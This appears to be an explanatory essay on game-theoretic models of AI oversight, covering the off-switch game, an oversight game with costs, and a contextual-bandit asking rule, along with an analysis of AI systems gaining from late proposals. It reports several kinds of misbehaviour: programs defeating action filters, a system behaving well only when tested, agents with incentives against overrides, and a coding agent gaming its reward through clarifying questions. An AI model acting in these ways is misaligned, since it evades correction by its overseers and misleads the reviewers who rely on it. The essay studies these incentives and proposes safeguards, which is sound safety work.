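Ordinary sign-off falls between these cases. A program that ignores overrides will keep proposing option A, and reviewers will have to replace it 80 times in every 100. One that adapts may find better proposals, or ways to get bad ones past the reviewers. If A is really worth less than 10, the safest fix is to correct its value in the reward, so that even a program that ignores overrides has an incentive to propose something else.

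These are small artificial worlds, and the proofs cover programs that store a separate value for every state and action, which a large language model does not do. But Langlois and Everitt cite a separate experiment, by Saunders and others, in which a program learned during training to produce inputs that defeated the filter on its actions.

### Why uncertainty can make a system accept correction

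A different approach is to give the system an incentive to seek the reviewer's judgement. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility but doesn't know exactly what she values. The robot can act at once, which gives her an unknown utility *U*; switch itself off, which gives her 0; or announce the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a game of incomplete information, in which chance determines the action's value and only the person knows it.

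Suppose a robot thinks there is a 60% chance that an action is worth 10 to the person overseeing it and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the robot waits for her decision and she always chooses correctly, only the good action goes ahead, so waiting is worth 6 on average, and the robot gains 4 by leaving its off switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the person is rational, waiting is never worse than acting at once or switching itself off, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

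The result weakens when she makes mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, so it is better than acting only when *e* is below 40%. In this example, the robot should defer whenever she is less likely to be wrong than it is, so a robot that is 95% sure the action is good should wait only if she is wrong less than 5% of the time.

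Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err more often when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about *U* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

Here π′ is how sharply the person's chance of allowing the action rises with the action's value, and Pr(C) is the chance that she goes against the robot's best guess. The first term is large if the robot is uncertain and her choices track the action's value. The second is the value her interventions would lose if they were random. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because the car is fairly certain what to do and the toddler's choices are poor.

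A reviewer who approves everything unread also removes a robot's incentive to ask. Her answer carries no information, so a robot that expects the action to be good gains nothing by waiting, and even a slight drawback to asking makes acting alone more attractive. Approval fatigue could therefore weaken both a system's reason to ask and the reviewer's ability to catch errors.

Making a robot extremely uncertain doesn't solve the problem, because it then can't tell which actions are worth proposing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that excess uncertainty makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. In the model, the person's decision is also the robot's only source of information about her preferences. If the robot had other sources, it might do better to disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

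In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) considers an agent that treats its goal as settled and sees no corrective value in an override. Such an agent has an incentive to make overrides less likely, even if its goal is harmless. Clark does not predict that agents will act on this incentive, and leaves open whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

### When asking and overseeing both have a cost

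The off-switch game puts no penalty on waiting, but real reviewers have limited time. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025, revised 2026) models an agent that chooses to "play", meaning act alone, or "ask", while a person simultaneously chooses to "trust" or "oversee". She can change the action only if the agent asks and she oversees. This arrangement is weaker than a consent rule enforced by software, because an agent that plays will act whatever she chose.

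In the main version, the agent and the person share one reward, which deducts a large penalty for an unsafe action and small penalties for asking and overseeing. Overman and Bayati prove that if at least one pair of policies avoids every unsafe action, one of those safe pairs has the lowest oversight penalty. Neither side can lower that penalty by changing only its own policy while keeping the pair safe.

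They also prove that when the agent gains by playing instead of asking, the person doesn't lose. This requires that a change in either side's policy alter that side's payoff by the same amount as it alters a common measure, and that the person not benefit merely from being asked. With a shared reward, the result is almost automatic, because anything that helps one side helps the other.

The guarantee weakens quickly if the person's and the system's rewards differ. When each side's reward departs from a common one by at most κ per step, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the person could lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ). With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that is 40, compared with a penalty of 50 for an unsafe step in one of Overman and Bayati's tests.

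*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* gives an explicit condition for asking. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, assumes that the agent knows whether its proposal is dangerous but not how much the person would mind. Let *H* be the harm to a person who would want the action stopped, *b* the probability that this reviewer is such a person, *k* the cost of asking and *o* the cost of overseeing. An agent that knows its proposal is dangerous should ask if

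*b* > *k*/(*H* − *o*)

In Tong's example, a warehouse robot detects a damaged shelf that its operator can't see. Taking an item from that shelf would do 840 units of harm on average. Asking costs 100 and overseeing costs nothing, so the robot should ask if *b* exceeds about 12%. If overseeing cost 700, the threshold would be 71%, and a robot that put *b* at 50% should no longer ask. The costs in Tong's example don't depend on lead time, but the formula suggests that even a cooperative agent has less reason to ask once intervening becomes expensive.

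The condition also assumes that the operator understands a request as a warning. Before the robot asks, she thinks there is a 30% chance of danger and a 70% chance of a safe retrieval worth 430, for an average value of 49. She would oversee without a warning only if she put the chance of danger above about 34%. If a request doesn't change her mind, she will trust the robot, so asking is pointless and the load falls. Tong suggests making requests scarce enough to be informative, which is another argument against asking about everything.

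Experience can also correct her, either because she sees accidents or because she learns what a request means. In the second case, the robot may have to accept a loss on a request that she approves today so that she takes the next one seriously. If next time counts 90% as much as today, always warning her of danger is better than never asking when *b* exceeds about 13%, rather than 12%.

Overman and Bayati tested whether two language models, one acting as the agent and the other as the "human", could learn to coordinate in this way. They built 144 scenarios of assistants using tools, such as a request to give guests access to a smart lock without saying for how long. After training, the agent asked in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones, and the "human" oversaw in 99.8% and 2.7%. This is observed behaviour, but no people took part, and the researchers had marked the risky situations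 and built penalties for them into the reward. In ordinary use, much of the problem is working out which situations are risky.

### Could a system gain by proposing late?

The following is an inference from these models and the threshold *c*(*t*)/*L*, not a finding from any of them. If overrides cost more near execution, reviewers should accept a larger share of late proposals. A system rewarded for each acceptance therefore earns more by proposing late, even if its proposals are no better.

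As in the dialysis example, a wrong decision costs $100, and an override costs $20 ten days ahead or $75 twelve hours ahead. Of 100 proposals, the reviewer correctly estimates the chance of error as 10% for 60, 50% for 30 and 90% for 10. To isolate the effect of cost, we assume she learns nothing more by waiting.

| | Ten days ahead | Twelve hours ahead |
|---|---|---|
| She overrides if the chance of error exceeds | 20% | 75% |
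| Proposals accepted | 60 | 90 |
| Loss from accepted errors | $600 | $2,100 |
| Cost of overrides | $800 | $750 |
| Total cost | $1,400 | $2,850 |

Acceptance rises by half while the total cost doubles. This can happen without any intent to pressure people, as long as the system's timing varies and training favours whatever gets accepted. It could also happen if a vendor tested several versions and released the one with the highest acceptance rate, without noticing that this version made its proposals later than the others.

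The inference fails if reviewers reject late proposals on principle, or if proposals often expire before anyone answers. It also depends on what the training log records. If the learner gives credit only to executed proposals, every proposal it learns from was accepted, whether early or late, so training doesn't favor delay. A learner that records each proposal with the reviewer's verdict can learn that late proposals are accepted more often.

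In the closest observed case, the coding agent Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. It did so because its developer, Cursor, had based part of the reward on the edits Composer made, with no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that edits were becoming less frequent and changed the reward. This is Cursor's own account, and it concerns questions rather than late proposals, but it shows that an agent in training can learn when to involve a person for reasons unrelated to whether the person is needed.

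### Minimum notice and rewards that don't depend on approval

A minimum notice rule would bar proposals that arrive too close to execution. In the example, ten days' notice keeps the reviewer's threshold at 20%. The deadline should fall before a steep rise in override cost, since a system that gains from delay will tend to propose just before the deadline. Emergencies need an exception, and someone other than the system should decide what counts as an emergency. An AI agent can raise the override cost within minutes, so the rule should instead require it to ask before building other work on the proposal.

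The developer can also stop rewarding approval and instead have specialists judge a random sample of proposals without knowing when they arrived or what the reviewer decided. A proposal would then earn the same score whether it arrived early or late. This removes the gain from delay but gives the system no reason to propose early, so it works best together with minimum notice. The developer could also charge the system, for each proposal, what an override would cost at that time. If each acceptance in the example earned $100, the early proposals would earn $4,000 in total after these charges and the late ones $1,500.

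A learning system that ignored approvals entirely would discard reviewers' knowledge. Early approvals are more useful for training than later ones because overriding is easier early on, and a reviewer who can easily override a proposal accepts it only if she thinks it is probably right.

A system can still have an incentive to avoid review even when its reward doesn't include approval. In Langlois and Everitt's simulation experiment, the reward had nothing to do with approval, yet the evolution strategy learned to behave well only when tested, because an override would have reduced its reward. Developers therefore still have to check for evasion, and one simple way is to compare lead times across successive versions of a system. If acceptance rises as lead times shrink, and specialists who judge the proposals blind see no improvement, the system is probably benefiting from late requests.
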